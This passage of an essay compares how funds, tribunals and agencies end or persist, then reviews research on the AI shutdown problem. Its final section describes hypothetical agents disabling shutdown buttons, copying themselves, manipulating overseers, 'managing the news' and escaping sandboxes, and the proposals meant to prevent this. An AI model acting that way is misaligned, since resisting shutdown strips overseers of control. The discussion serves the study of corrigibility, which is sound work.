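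The calculation also depends on the fund selling its assets for close to their stated value. If the fund held private companies and could get only $83 a share after costs, its investors would do better to sell their shares for $85.

### Biotechnology companies with more cash than market value

After a biotechnology company's main drug fails, it may have little left but cash. Its market value may then fall below its cash holdings, because investors expect the managers to spend the money on another drug. Activist investors have pressed companies in this position to liquidate.

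Suppose a company has $100 million, spends $40 million a year and has a market value of $70 million. Liquidating now might return $90 million after severance pay and other debts. In a year it might return only $50 million, so managers can defeat the case for liquidation by prolonging the discussion. A closed-end fund's assets shrink much more slowly during such a delay.

The managers may still be right to continue. If spending the whole $100 million would give the company a one-in-five chance of a drug worth $600 million, the gamble is worth $120 million on average, and shareholders should take it. If the chance is one in ten, the gamble is worth only $60 million, and they should liquidate and take the $90 million. The managers know far more about the chance of success than the shareholders do, but they keep their jobs only if the company continues.

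### Paying a chief executive to close the company

Inderst and Müller (2004), in *Incentives for CEOs to Make Decisions That May Cost Them Their Jobs*, start from the problem that shareholders who order a closure might close a good company. In their model, the owners therefore leave the decision to the chief executive and pay him with a combination of severance and stock options.

Suppose an executive gets $3 million in severance if he closes the company. If he continues, his options pay $10 million if the company succeeds and nothing if it fails. He will continue only if he thinks the chance of success is above 30 percent. If he were guaranteed $4 million for continuing, he would never choose to close. But if the severance were too generous, he would have little reason to make the company succeed.

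Some evidence suggests that executive ownership encourages voluntary liquidation. In *CEO incentive plans and corporate liquidation policy*, Mehran, Nogler and Schwartz (1998) studied 30 industrial firms that voluntarily liquidated between 1975 and 1986. Liquidation was more likely where the chief executive held more shares and options, and also where outsiders had tried to gain control. It increased shareholder value. Few of the top executives found comparable jobs afterwards, but at least 41 percent of the chief executives who downsized were better off for it.

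Thirty firms is a small sample, and a chief executive with a large stake may be unusual in other ways, such as having founded the company and being ready to retire. *Live or let die?*, another study of voluntary liquidations, found that founding family members and other insiders dominated the boards of liquidating firms. This is hard to reconcile with Mehran and colleagues' finding that firms with more outside directors were more likely to liquidate. Both studies, however, link liquidation to high inside ownership. So does *Preserving firm value through exit*, which also lists takeover pressure and low debt among the factors that lead managers to liquidate.

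The last item can be reconciled with Jensen's call for more debt, because debt mostly forces managers to hand over cash while the company continues. When an indebted company liquidates, its lenders are paid first, so shareholders and executives who own shares have less to gain from closing it.

### Attempts to open closed-end funds

Activists who target a closed-end fund often ask it to "open-end", or convert to an ordinary mutual fund, instead of liquidating. The fund may then continue, but investors who want to leave can redeem their shares for the full value of the underlying assets rather than sell them at a discount.

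Bradley, Brav and colleagues (2008), in *Activist Arbitrage*, collected every such attempt they could find at 142 American stock funds between 1988 and 2003. Their analysis of discounts covers 127 attempts. Activists targeted only 3 or 4 percent of the funds each year in the early 1990s, but about 30 percent in both 1999 and 2002. Bradley and colleagues attribute much of the increase to a 1992 reform by the Securities and Exchange Commission. Before then, shareholders who discussed a coming vote with each other could be treated as soliciting proxies, which required them to file papers with the commission first.

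The number of funds that opened, merged or liquidated did not change significantly after the reform, so the share of attempts that led to one of these outcomes must have fallen.

Discounts at the targeted funds averaged 21 percent two years before an attempt and 5.6 percent three years after it, counting opened funds as having no discount. Large discounts tend to shrink anyway, so the researchers also compared each fund with untargeted funds that had started with a similar discount. By the third year, the targeted funds' discounts were about 8 percentage points lower than the others'.

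For the funds that stayed closed, this advantage disappeared within two years, although their managers typically responded to an attempt with measures to reduce the discount. Shareholders got a lasting gain mainly where the fund opened, merged or liquidated.

### How managers delay an ending

The Emerging Germany Fund used several defenses. In April 1997 its shareholders rejected a proposal from the activist Phillip Goldstein, by 3.6 million votes to 2.7 million, after the fund advised them to oppose it. Early the next year the fund began paying out at least 10 percent of its assets annually. When Goldstein nominated himself and three others as directors, the fund withdrew the notice of its shareholder meeting and sued him and another investor, Ron Olin. Olin's firms kept buying shares. By the end of 1998 the managers had given in and proposed opening the fund, and the fund opened in May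 1999.

The table applies four common defenses to the fund with $100 of assets behind each $85 share.

| Defense | How it delays an ending |
|---|---|
| Staggered board | Only some directors face election each year, so an activist has to win at least two annual votes to control the board |
| High voting threshold | If opening needs two-thirds of all shares and 70 percent of them vote, an activist needs 95 percent of the votes cast |
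| Share buyback | Buying a tenth of the shares at $85 raises the assets behind each remaining share to $101.67 and lets impatient holders sell |
| Partial return of capital | Paying out $10 a share gives holders $1.50 of the $15 discount, and the manager keeps nine-tenths of the fund |

Bradley and colleagues estimated that a staggered board added almost three years to the time an activist needed to open a fund. Among funds more than three years old, the share with a staggered board rose from 9 percent in 1988–1992 to 67 percent in 1999–2002, apparently because managers had noticed this delay.

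Buybacks and payouts give shareholders something, which makes them harder to oppose. But a fund may also offer a buyback in exchange for a standstill agreement, in which the activist promises to leave the fund alone. Such agreements can last several years, according to Mutual Fund Observer. The investor best able to force a liquidation then has a reason to stop trying, and small shareholders are left with the same manager.

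### Saba Capital and the British trusts

In December 2024 Saba Capital, a New York hedge fund run by Boaz Weinstein, began a campaign to replace the boards of seven British investment trusts. It lost all seven votes early the next year. At Baillie Gifford US Growth, other shareholders cast 98.5 percent of their votes against Saba, according to Portfolio Adviser's *Saba loses Keystone and Baillie Gifford US Growth votes*.

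The last of the seven was Edinburgh Worldwide, where 63.8 percent of votes went against Saba in February 2025. Sanders reports in *Saba Capital suffers seventh consecutive defeat in trust battle saga* that Saba planned to manage the trust and invest its money in other discounted trusts.

Saba tried again in January 2026 and lost by 53.2 percent to 46.8. Portfolio Adviser's *Edinburgh Worldwide IT shareholders reject Saba proposals* reports that 92.7 percent of the votes not cast by Saba went against it. Saba held about 30 percent of the shares, and about 70 percent of all shares were voted, so it must have cast roughly 43 of every 100 votes. Very few other shareholders supported Saba, but it still came within 3.2 percentage points of half the vote.

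Saba won in April with 62.8 percent of the vote. Baxter (2026), in *Saba gains control of Edinburgh Worldwide*, reports that some of the original shareholders had left and that another American investment fund with a large holding had turned against the board. The trust's chair, Jonathan Simpson-Dent, said that Saba's repeated attacks had worn down small investors, and that institutions interested in the trust's stake in SpaceX had replaced them. If he is right, Saba won mostly because of turnover among shareholders rather than by persuading existing ones.

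Low turnout makes it easier for a large minority shareholder to win a vote. A holder of 30 percent of a trust has a simple majority alone if fewer than 60 percent of the shares are voted. In June, Saba's nominees replaced the board of a second trust, Impax Environmental Markets, on a turnout of 44 percent, according to Investment Week's *Impax Environmental Markets board ousted and replaced by Saba nominees* (2026). Baxter had put Saba's stake in the trust at about 29.9 percent. If Saba still held that stake and voted all of it, it cast about two-thirds of the votes.

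Sanders (2026) reports in *‘Puppet master’ Saba to lead combined Edinburgh Worldwide and Impax Environmental Markets* that the two trusts announced plans in November to merge, with Saba in charge. Neither trust is ending. Under Saba's plan, Edinburgh Worldwide's shareholders could sell their shares back for the value of the assets, minus costs. Those who want cash could get nearly as much as they would in a liquidation, while the trust continues under a new manager.

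A third trust, SDCL Efficiency Income, is closer to a real ending because it is in a managed wind-down. In September, its largest shareholder, Saba, proposed putting Weinstein on the trust's board, according to Investment Week's *Saba founder Boaz Weinstein puts himself forward to join SDCL Efficiency Income* (2026).

### What the managers say

Simpson-Dent mainly complained that Saba wanted control. City AM's *War of words erupts after Saba wins trust shareholder showdown* reports that, before the deciding vote, he accused Saba of breaking a promise to let shareholders vote on the cash offer first. Without the offer, shareholders could have been locked into a trust that Saba ran. Saba planned to manage the money itself, which makes his complaint hard to dismiss.

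Managers also argue that forced changes destroy value, as Gore Street Energy Storage, another of Saba's targets, did in August 2026. The argument is strongest for trusts like Gore Street, whose battery projects take longer to sell than listed shares. Fights also cost money, and Herald's chair said after its 2025 vote that shareholders couldn't reclaim the expense from Saba.

The American fund industry's trade body, ICI, adds that activists discourage firms from starting new funds. The number of traditional listed closed-end funds in the United States fell by a quarter between 2007 and 2019, to 494. Activism may have contributed to the decline, but so could other factors that made these funds less popular.

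Weinstein claims that the campaign has gained shareholders in British trusts £1.2 billion, according to Hedgeweek's *Saba's Weinstein claims £1.2bn gain for UK investment trust*. Such estimates depend on what would have happened anyway. Bradley and colleagues first estimated that the 1992 reform was worth $124 million a year to American fund shareholders, but lowered the estimate to $32 million after allowing for the tendency of large discounts to shrink by themselves.

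Even when activism produces a real gain for investors, it may not make them richer on average. In the model from *Activist arbitrage, lifeboats, and closed-end funds*, activism transfers wealth from managers to investors, but investors expect this and pay more for their shares beforehand.

Listed funds are easier than most organizations to end against their managers' wishes, because the shareholders who would receive the money also have the votes, and any of them can buy more shares to gain more votes. Taxpayers who want a state to close a useless licensing board have no similar way to gain votes in the legislature.

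An investor with the power to end a fund may choose not to. An activist with 30 percent of the fund in the earlier example would make $39 million from a liquidation. If it took over as manager instead, it could offer the shareholders cash, sell some of its own shares at close to full value, and collect the whole annual fee on what remained.

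## What survives a formal dissolution

A listed fund can sell the shares it holds, pay everyone and leave little behind except some files. A war crimes court leaves more unfinished when it closes, because the people it convicted are still in prison.

An organization's duties, functions, staff, assets, records, name and network can each survive its dissolution, and they often go to different places. The Resolution Trust Corporation's lawsuits went to the FDIC, while most of its staff left. Freedom to Marry's records went to Yale, and some of its employees went to a new campaign. The network is the hardest of these to dissolve because nobody owns it, and people who worked together and still want the same thing can stay in touch.

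Some of an organization's obligations and functions have to continue after it closes. An employee who is 35 when her agency closes may still be drawing a pension 50 years later. People with claims against a closed body need someone to sue, and a prisoner who finds new evidence needs a court that can review it. None of them agreed to the closure, so it would be unfair for it to leave them worse off, and they would have good reason to oppose it if it did.

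The same duties can also help an organization avoid closing. A body that must stay open until its last pensioner dies, and that decides how many staff it needs for that work, could outlast most agencies with no planned end date.

### The tribunals' deadlines

The UN Security Council set up criminal tribunals for the former Yugoslavia in 1993 and for Rwanda in 1994. In resolution 1503 of August 2003, it endorsed three target dates for finishing their work.

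| Target | Rwanda tribunal | Yugoslavia tribunal |
|---|---|---|
| Finish investigations by the end of 2004 | Roughly met | Roughly met |
| Finish trials, apart from appeals, by the end of 2008 | Last judgment December 2012, four years late | Last judgment November 2017, almost nine years late |
| Finish all work in 2010 | Closed December 2015, five years late | Closed December 2017, seven years late |

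The tribunals controlled the investigations and met that target, but the trials depended on other people. Serbia didn't arrest Ratko Mladić, the Bosnian Serb general, until May 2011, after the tribunal's deadline for finishing all its work. Closing on time would have rewarded him for hiding. The tribunals also lost many experienced staff while the UN argued over whether to pay them to stay.

The closing dates understate the delay, because each tribunal handed unfinished work to a successor court. That court decided Mladić's appeal in 2021 and finished a retrial of two Serbian security officials, including the appeal, in 2023. Its case against Félicien Kabuga, a businessman charged with genocide in Rwanda, formally ended on May 20, 2026, four days after the court confirmed his death and more than 15 years after the 2010 target.

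### A temporary court without a closing date

The successor is the International Residual Mechanism for Criminal Tribunals (IRMCT), usually called the Mechanism. The Council created it in December 2010, five years before the first tribunal closed. Security Council Report, an independent organization that follows the Council, quotes the founding resolution in its *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) as calling for a "small, temporary and efficient structure" that would shrink over time. The Mechanism inherited the tribunals' jurisdiction, but it can't indict anyone new for war crimes. It can bring new charges only for offenses such as contempt of court.

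According to *President Gatti Santana briefs the UN Security Council*, the IRMCT's account of a December 2025 briefing, the Mechanism was still protecting about 3,200 victims and witnesses, supervising the sentences of 40 prisoners, helping national prosecutors and looking after the archives. It was also supporting people in Niger who had been acquitted by the Rwanda tribunal or had served their sentences. A judge has ruled that its duty to support them ends after December 31, 2026.

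These tasks end in different ways. With no more trials, the number of prisoners should only fall. The archives need a permanent keeper, but it doesn't have to be a court. Help for national prosecutors can continue for as long as they want it, and would be the easiest task to expand if a residual body wanted to grow. The Mechanism's chief prosecutor, Serge Brammertz, has told the Council that more than 2,000 suspects still have to be dealt with in the former Yugoslavia, and his office has been sharing more evidence with national authorities.

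The United Nations' *Briefing Security Council, International Residual Mechanism for Criminal Tribunals Head*, on the same December meeting, reports that the Mechanism has cut about 70 percent of its staff and 50 percent of its budget over six years. If both figures are right, spending per remaining employee rose by about two-thirds (0.5 / 0.3 = 1.67). This isn't necessarily waste, since an archive or a detention unit costs much the same however few people work there, but staff numbers alone overstate how much the Mechanism has shrunk.

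In February 2026, the UN's internal auditors found that the Mechanism was still carrying out a relevant mandate, but that its structure was "no longer fit for purpose" and that it had no completion plan for the institution as a whole. They warned that it might therefore operate for longer than justified. The Council had already asked in 2022 for clear projections of when the work would be finished.

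### The Council fails to agree

The founding resolution gave the Mechanism four years, then further two-year periods "unless the Council decides otherwise." The first branch opened in July 2012, so by June 30, 2026 the Mechanism had completed its initial term and five two-year periods.

The Mechanism's wording appears to reverse a sunset clause, because the Mechanism continues if the Council does nothing, and any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution to close it. An ordinary UN mission closes when its mandate runs out, so any permanent member can end one by vetoing the renewal. Early in 2026 the United States thought the UN's mission in the Yemeni port of Hodeidah had "outlived its usefulness." The Council gave it a final two months, and it closed at the end of March, as Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) recounts.

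Russia wants the Mechanism closed, and told the Council in December 2025 that its existence "seems absurd" when it has no trials left. Russia asked for the remaining functions to go to national authorities and other UN bodies. Most other members also want a smaller Mechanism. *The Mechanism should be a small temporary and efficient structure*, a statement published by the UK government, supports moving some functions to states or other institutions. Members disagree mainly over whether to set a deadline before deciding who will take each duty.

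Brammertz's appointment gave Russia some leverage, because his term expired on June 30 and extending it did require a resolution. On July 1 Security Council Report's *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) said members were still negotiating. Two days later, according to *Русија* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik Serbia, Russia's foreign ministry announced that the Mechanism had ceased to exist because the Council had passed no resolution to continue it. On July 27 Latif's *Kraj Haga, sloboda za Mladića?* (2026), in the Bosnian newspaper Avaz, reported that the talks were still deadlocked and that China backed Russia's demand for a closing date. The article is openly hostile to Russia's position and maintains that the legal mandate had not lapsed.

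The founding resolution's wording favors the view that the Mechanism continues automatically, but past practice supports it less. Security Council Report's *Council to Vote on the International Residual Mechanism for Criminal Tribunals* (2020) described a resolution "extending the operating period," which was due to expire on June 30, 2020. If the Mechanism continued automatically, it's not obvious why that period needed extending.

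The Council adopted its last resolution before the deadlock in June 2024, by 14 votes with Russia abstaining. In practice, the Mechanism carried on after June 30. When Mladić died in a hospital in The Hague later that summer, the Mechanism confirmed his death and said he had been waiting to move to another country to serve the rest of his sentence, according to NSPM's *Међународни резидуални механизам за кривичне судове у Хагу*.

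Mladić's case also shows that Russia had a practical reason for its demand. Russia had been calling for his release on humanitarian grounds, and the Mechanism's president had refused it in May. The president decides whether prisoners go free early, so closing the Mechanism would have meant giving that decision to somebody else. Brammertz told the Council in June that the Mechanism should keep ultimate responsibility for the prisoners because the UN had imprisoned them on its own authority (IRMCT, 2026). He has an interest in the institution, but his point is fair.

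### A smaller board, a private project and some fellowships

Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887 to regulate railroads, weakened it in 1980, and closed it at the end of 1995. The law that abolished it also created the Surface Transportation Board, with a smaller staff, to handle railroad mergers, disputes over rail rates, and the building and abandonment of lines. Registration of trucking companies went to the Department of Transportation. The three remaining commissioners became the board's first members, and the commission's orders stayed in force until somebody changed them.

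Congress later strengthened the board. In 2008 it gave the board the power to investigate late passenger trains. In 2015 it took the board out of the Department of Transportation, where it had been housed for administrative purposes, and raised the number of members from three to five.

The 9/11 Commission had no official successor, but when it closed in August 2004, its ten members set up a nonprofit, the 9/11 Public Discourse Project, and raised private money to press for their 41 recommendations. They had lost their subpoena power and public funding, but they were well known and their report was a bestseller. In December 2005 they published a report card on the government, with five Fs and a single A minus, and closed the project at the end of that month. The commission's two chairs still worked together afterward, issuing another report card in 2011 through a different private group.

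Atlantic Philanthropies put its fellowship money into seven programs at universities and other institutions around the world. One, at the London School of Economics, is for people working on inequality. Another, based at Trinity College Dublin and the University of California, San Francisco, trains people to reduce the harm from dementia. A separate institute in Oxford connects the fellows with each other. The hosts run the programs, and Atlantic can't correct them now that it has dissolved. The London program is also a spend-down, planned to last about 20 years.

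### A score for what continues

A rough way to compare these endings is to give 0, 1 or 2 points for how much of four things continues:

- **Budget:** the yearly spending that still comes from the same source.
- **Staff:** the people who go on doing the work.
- **Powers:** the decisions that the old body could make and the new one still can.
- **Discretion:** how free the new body is to choose its work and decide when to stop.

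A score of 0 means that less than a tenth survived, 1 means a tenth to a half, and 2 means more than half. The baseline is the organization at the time somebody decided to close it, because a wind-down itself reduces the staff. Powers and discretion have no natural unit, so those scores are judgments.

| Dissolved body and what followed | Budget | Staff | Powers | Discretion | Total out of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
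| Texas Lottery Commission, moved to a licensing department | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| Interstate Commerce Commission, replaced by the board | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| UN tribunals, replaced by the Mechanism (as of 2018) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 9/11 Commission, followed by the private project | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Atlantic Philanthropies, followed by the fellowships | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Atlantic gets no points for budget because $740 million over 20 years is $37 million a year, about 9 percent of the $400 million a year that its trustees planned to spend in 2002.

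The discretion column deserves more attention than the total, because a small board that can take on new work may grow again, as the railroad board did, while an office that can only pay pensions will close when no pensioners are left, even if its budget is large. The score also doesn't measure whether an organization's goals survive. Atlantic scores 1, although its fellowships may for decades promote what Feeney cared about.

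### What transfers do to the death rate

Suppose 1,000 agencies start together and 4 percent of those remaining end each year, roughly the rate for new American agencies. After 25 years, about 640 will have ended. If only 22 percent of those endings were outright closures, as in Glor's data on federal executive bodies, about 140 agencies would have closed without replacement, and the other 500 would have merged, split or passed their work to others.

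So the same history gives a death rate of 64 percent or 14 percent. The lower figure is probably too low for the agencies Lewis studied, since he didn't count an agency as dead just because its work had moved. It also depends on counting every transfer as full survival, which would include the Interstate Commerce Commission even though most of what it once did had stopped. Researchers could avoid choosing between the two figures by recording what share of each agency's budget, staff and powers continued.

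### Another outlet, or an orderly ending?

A successor may exist because people who wanted an organization to survive found another way to keep it going. It may also have made the closure possible, by taking over duties to people such as prisoners or pensioners who would otherwise have been abandoned. A high persistence score is consistent with either explanation.

Knowing who asked for a successor helps explain why it was created. If staff proposed it after learning they would lose their jobs, self-preservation is a likely motive. The Council created the Mechanism itself, while the tribunals were still busy. Congress kept some railroad regulation partly because businesses that could ship by only one railroad wanted protection from high prices. They would have wanted a regulator whether or not the old agency's employees wanted to keep their jobs.

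The successor's later conduct is better evidence. A body that exists to finish leftover duties should shrink as those duties do, hand off work that another institution can do, and not look for more. The 9/11 commissioners could have kept their project going for as long as donors funded it, but they closed it after 16 months, which suggests they cared more about getting their recommendations adopted than about having an organization.

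The Mechanism's record on winding itself down is mixed. Its president, Graciela Gatti Santana, supported moving the archives and the technical side of helping national prosecutors to the UN Secretariat, and told the Council this would materially reduce the resources the Mechanism needed. That suggests she was not trying to protect the institution above all else. But after 14 years and repeated requests, the Mechanism still had no overall plan for finishing, and only its own officials know how many people the remaining work requires.

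Transferring those two functions would be a good test of Russia's complaint. The Mechanism would have little left except its prisoners, its protected witnesses and occasional requests to review a judgment, so its staff should shrink again. If it kept the same number of people, the complaint would be much harder to dismiss.

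## Whether these precedents help in building AI that accepts shutdown

The Security Council has struggled to close the Mechanism, but nobody expects its staff to barricade the building or open a secret second court in another city. People who study AI safety do worry about the equivalent. Thornley, in *The Shutdown Problem*, suggests that a capable AI agent might disable its off switch, copy itself to new servers, or make promises and threats. He defines the shutdown problem as designing agents that meet three requirements:

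1. They shut down when someone presses a shutdown button.
2. They don't try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button.
3. They otherwise pursue their goals competently.

A program that never does anything meets the first two. MuZero, a game-playing system from the AI company DeepMind, meets all three, but only because it doesn't know that people could switch it off and couldn't stop them anyway. The difficulty starts with agents that understand their situation and can do something about it. (Words like "know" and "want" describe how an agent behaves, whatever is or isn't going on inside it.)

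An agent with the goal of being shut down might do something alarming to make people press the shutdown button, which is a reason to forbid agents from causing their own shutdown.

### What an agent gains by staying on

Suppose an agent's only goal is to discover facts, and it can find 10 a day for 10 days. There is a 50 percent chance that its programmers will press its shutdown button after the first day. The agent can spend that day either finding facts or disabling the button.

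- **Ignoring the button:** 10 + 0.5 × 90 = 55 facts on average.
- **Disabling it:** 0 + 90 = 90 facts.

The agent does better by disabling the shutdown button whenever the chance of shutdown is more than one in nine. This holds whether the agent is making paperclips or raising money for charity. The exceptions are goals that the agent can finish on the first day and goals that shutdown itself would serve.

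An agent that cared only about the facts it finds today would not interfere with its shutdown button, but it wouldn't be much use. Thornley proves that patience conflicts with safety, because a more patient agent will give up more to prevent a shutdown. A useful agent should prefer finding 101 facts tomorrow to finding 50 today. If it also sees no difference between shutting down tomorrow morning and finding nothing tomorrow, it will give up 50 facts today to prevent a shutdown tomorrow.

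An agent punished for touching its shutdown button would still gain from keeping people away from the button, so it would look for a way to do so that the penalty didn't cover. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) compares adding such a penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. Thornley adds that developers could train an agent not to block the button and still not know what it had learned. It might have learned to avoid only the methods they tested, and might later build a decoy button or talk people out of pressing the real one. Its aversion to blocking the button might also be too weak to resist an unusually good opportunity.

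### Making the agent indifferent

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined someone with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. A clever AI would try to take control of the detonator or the person holding it. Armstrong proposed making the AI indifferent to being destroyed, so that it had no reason to try.

Soares and colleagues analyzed this idea in a simple model. The agent acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. The agent gets its ordinary payoff if they don't press the button, and a separate payoff for shutting down if they do. The difficulty is choosing the size of the shutdown payoff.

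Suppose the agent's payoff is 100 from ordinary work and *c* from shutdown, and there is a 50 percent chance that the programmers will press the button. If the agent leaves the button alone, its expected payoff is 50 + *c*/2. It could instead disable the button or trick the programmers into pressing it. Either action would lower its payoff by 10, so it would get 90 from disabling the button or *c* − 10 from tricking the programmers. It will leave the button alone only if *c* is between 80 and 120.

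| Cost of interfering with the button | Shutdown payoffs at which the agent leaves it alone |
|---|---|
| 10 | 80 to 120 |
| 1 | 98 to 102 |
| 0.1 | 99.8 to 100.2 |

A very capable agent can probably interfere with little effort, so the safe range for the shutdown payoff shrinks almost to a single number, which changes with the value of the agent's ordinary work. If the agent won a lottery that made that work worth 1,000, a shutdown payoff of 100 would be far too low. In Inderst and Müller's model, shareholders face a similar problem when they set a chief executive's severance pay.

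Soares and colleagues therefore consider a payoff that adjusts itself. If *U*<sub>N</sub> is the agent's ordinary utility, *U*<sub>S</sub> is its utility for shutting down, and *a* is its first action, the agent gets *U*<sub>S</sub> plus this correction whenever someone presses the button:

*f*(*a*) = E[*U*<sub>N</sub> | no press, *a*] − E[*U*<sub>S</sub> | press, *a*]

E is the expected value. On average, the agent gets the same value from shutting down as it would have expected from continuing, so it won't give up anything to make a button press more or less likely. It still shuts down when someone presses the button, because the correction doesn't depend on what it does after the press.

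This solves the original problem but creates two others. One concerns the machines and programs that the agent builds. Suppose it is writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site, and making the machines stop on command would take an extra minute. The agent won't spend that minute, however low a score *U*<sub>S</sub> gives to machines that keep running after a shutdown, because the correction offsets the low score. It behaves as if nobody will ever press the button, so it does not prepare for a press.

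The other problem is that the agent can gain by what Soares and colleagues call "managing the news". Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it just watches the coin, it gets 5 on average. But it could build a device that presses the button on tails. The button would then stay unpressed only on heads, so the agent's expected value without a press would rise to 10. The correction would therefore give it 10 on tails as well. An agent that couldn't reach its own button might instead commit itself to doing damage after bad news, so that people would press the button.

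Soares and colleagues thought that a different way of reasoning about what would have happened might fix the problem with the coin. They were less hopeful about fixing the problem with the machinery, because the method relies on compensating the agent for lost shutdown value. They also noted that "shut down" is hard to define. An agent halfway through constructing a building could endanger people by stopping immediately, but if it is allowed to make the site safe first, it might keep running for days.

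### Preferences only between lives of equal length

Thornley's theorems show that the difficulty isn't limited to this model. Suppose an agent could have a short life or a long one and discover 0 to 5 facts in either, which makes 36 pairs of a short life and a long one. If the agent prefers more facts to fewer within each length and meets some ordinary consistency conditions, it can be indifferent between the two lives in at most 6 pairs. In the other 30 or more, it prefers one life to the other, and another theorem implies that it will then try to prevent or cause a press of the shutdown button when it gets the chance.

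Indifference is therefore fragile. If an agent values a short life and a long life exactly equally, one added fact in favor of either is enough to make it want to stop or keep running.

One of the conditions is that the agent's preferences are complete. This roughly means that if the agent has no preference between two options, even a small improvement to one makes the agent prefer it. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes dropping this condition. He would train agents to have preferences only between "trajectories" (roughly, possible lives of the agent up to its shutdown) of the same length. An agent that likes paperclips would prefer a long life with five of them to a long life with four. But it would have no preference between a long life and a short one, however many paperclips either contained, and would choose between them at random.

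People have milder versions of such preferences. Someone might be unable to choose between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still be unable to choose if the mint has chocolate chips, even though they prefer mint with chips to plain mint.

Choosing at random sounds alarming, since it might mean resisting shutdown half the time. Thornley replies that real agents never choose directly between a long life and a short one. They choose between actions that make each more or less likely. In his example, resisting shutdown costs one paperclip but makes a late shutdown much more likely:

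| Action | If shutdown comes early | If shutdown comes late | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 paperclip (90% chance) | 3 paperclips (10% chance) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 paperclips (10% chance) | 2 paperclips (90% chance) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximizes the average number of paperclips will resist shutdown. Thornley's agent compares resisting and allowing shutdown separately for each length of life. Allowing shutdown gives it one more paperclip whether shutdown comes early or late. Resisting would only improve its chance of a long life, which it doesn't value, so it allows shutdown.

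Such an agent acts roughly like a person who is certain that nothing can change their chance of dying at any moment. This person would still save for the future, and the agent can still make long-term investments. But the person might also drive very fast. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn $1 honestly or steal $2, and will make a further $100 if it is still running afterwards. Theft leads to early shutdown 99 percent of the time, and honest work 1 percent of the time. Honest work is worth about $100 on average and theft about $3, but the agent steals because theft gets it an extra dollar whether or not it is shut down early.

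Thornley replies that people can shut the agent down, since it won't resist, and retrain it to care about not stealing. This is a good answer for a $2 theft but a weaker one for reckless acts that people can't undo, such as releasing a dangerous pathogen.

He answers several other objections:

- **Accidental resistance.** The agent might build a paperclip factory on top of the shutdown button because it was the most convenient site. Thornley would install several ways to shut it down, so that it is very unlikely to block them all by chance.
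- **Copies.** An exact copy would have the same preferences and would also accept shutdown. To make a capable agent with different preferences, the original would probably have to set up a training process, which people could watch for.
- **Managing the news.** The agent might build a robot in advance to resist shutdown on its behalf if a coin lands a certain way. Thornley accepts that his design permits this, but argues that building the robot costs resources, and that a large enough cost would make it not worth doing.

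Thornley and his coauthors have trained simple agents this way by giving them less reward for repeatedly choosing lives of the same length. The training worked well, but those agents were much simpler than the ones people now connect to web browsers and bank accounts.

### Agents that want to shut down

*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) proposes giving an AI its own shutdown as its only final goal, then making shutdown hard to reach. For example, developers worried about hacking could put the shutdown button in a safe with a cryptographic lock and offer the AI access in return for completing tasks. The AI would have to complete the tasks unless it could break the lock, in which case it would open the safe and switch itself off, alerting the developers to its new ability.

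Shutting down is an unusual goal because an AI that achieves it can't keep checking whether it succeeded. By contrast, an AI that wanted to make a thousand paperclips might become 99.999 percent sure that it had succeeded and still keep making or counting them to be surer. The shutdown goal works best if the AI wants to stay off permanently, because one that expected to wake up might first set up defenses to protect itself while it was off. But an AI that wanted to stay off permanently might still take drastic action first to prevent people from turning it back on.

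Soares and colleagues had already raised the main objection, that an AI which values shutdown highly might deliberately do harm so that people shut it down. Goldstein and Robinson imagine an AI that is supposed to produce cute pictures of animals but starts producing disturbing ones. They suggest responding with a slow shutdown, cutting the AI's computing power until it can't manipulate anyone but is still running. If good work led to shutdown within an hour and bad behavior led to a week of slow shutdown, the AI would do better to produce the cute pictures. If the scheme failed, the AI would be off and its developers could try again.

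The threat of a slow shutdown is believable if the AI is producing disturbing pictures, but much less so if it is attacking a power grid, because everyone would want it off at once. An AI that foresaw this would reach its goal fastest by behaving as badly as it could. In a footnote, Goldstein and Robinson suggest that people could let an AI shut down immediately if it was trying to disempower humanity, but this would achieve the AI's goal.

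They also expect a shutdown-seeking AI to build helpers that seek shutdown too, because it would worry about controlling them just as people worry about controlling it. This is not very reassuring, since an AI that expects to be shut down soon has little reason to care what its helpers do afterward.

Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, asks when a shutdown goal would be worth adding to other safety measures. In his version, the AI's primary goal is to be shut down, and it does useful work if it can't achieve that. Developers put it inside two nested sandboxes (closed computing environments), with an off button between them. They make the outer sandbox as strong as possible and the inner one deliberately weak, so that an AI with any worrying ability can easily get out to the button. Visiting a certain public website might also be enough to trigger shutdown, for example,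 so an AI that got onto the open web could switch itself off immediately.

Conitzer gives an informal proof that this would prevent anyone from ever creating a dangerous AI, if four assumptions hold:

1. For every dangerous combination of abilities, a lesser combination is enough to escape the inner sandbox.
2. Before building an AI with the dangerous combination, people test one that is strong enough to escape but less capable than the dangerous one.
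3. That AI escapes at once and presses the button.
4. People then stop building stronger AI.

He calls these assumptions strong and uses them to show what could go wrong. The first is that developers anticipate every dangerous ability, and the second is that capability doesn't make large, sudden jumps. The third is that the AI has acquired the goal its developers intended.

The fourth depends entirely on people, and it is the one that the history of planned endings gives most reason to doubt. A company whose product has switched itself off will be tempted to strengthen the inner sandbox and restart it. Conitzer worries that companies might do this repeatedly, each accepting a bit more risk than the last. The inner sandbox would then be like a fund's closing date that the manager can always extend by another year.

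Conitzer describes another problem that resembles what happened to Atlantic's grantees. An AI might fail to escape for years while people come to depend on it completely, and then one day find the way out. He therefore prefers puzzles that an AI either solves immediately or never solves. An AI might also waste time trying to escape, although he thinks developers could make it more rewarding for the AI to give up quickly and work.

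The goal of being shut down is most useful as a backup. If developers overlook one dangerous ability, the AI may first develop another that they did anticipate, which leads it to trigger its own shutdown. This helps only if the developers treat the shutdown as a warning.

### Organizational devices and their AI counterparts

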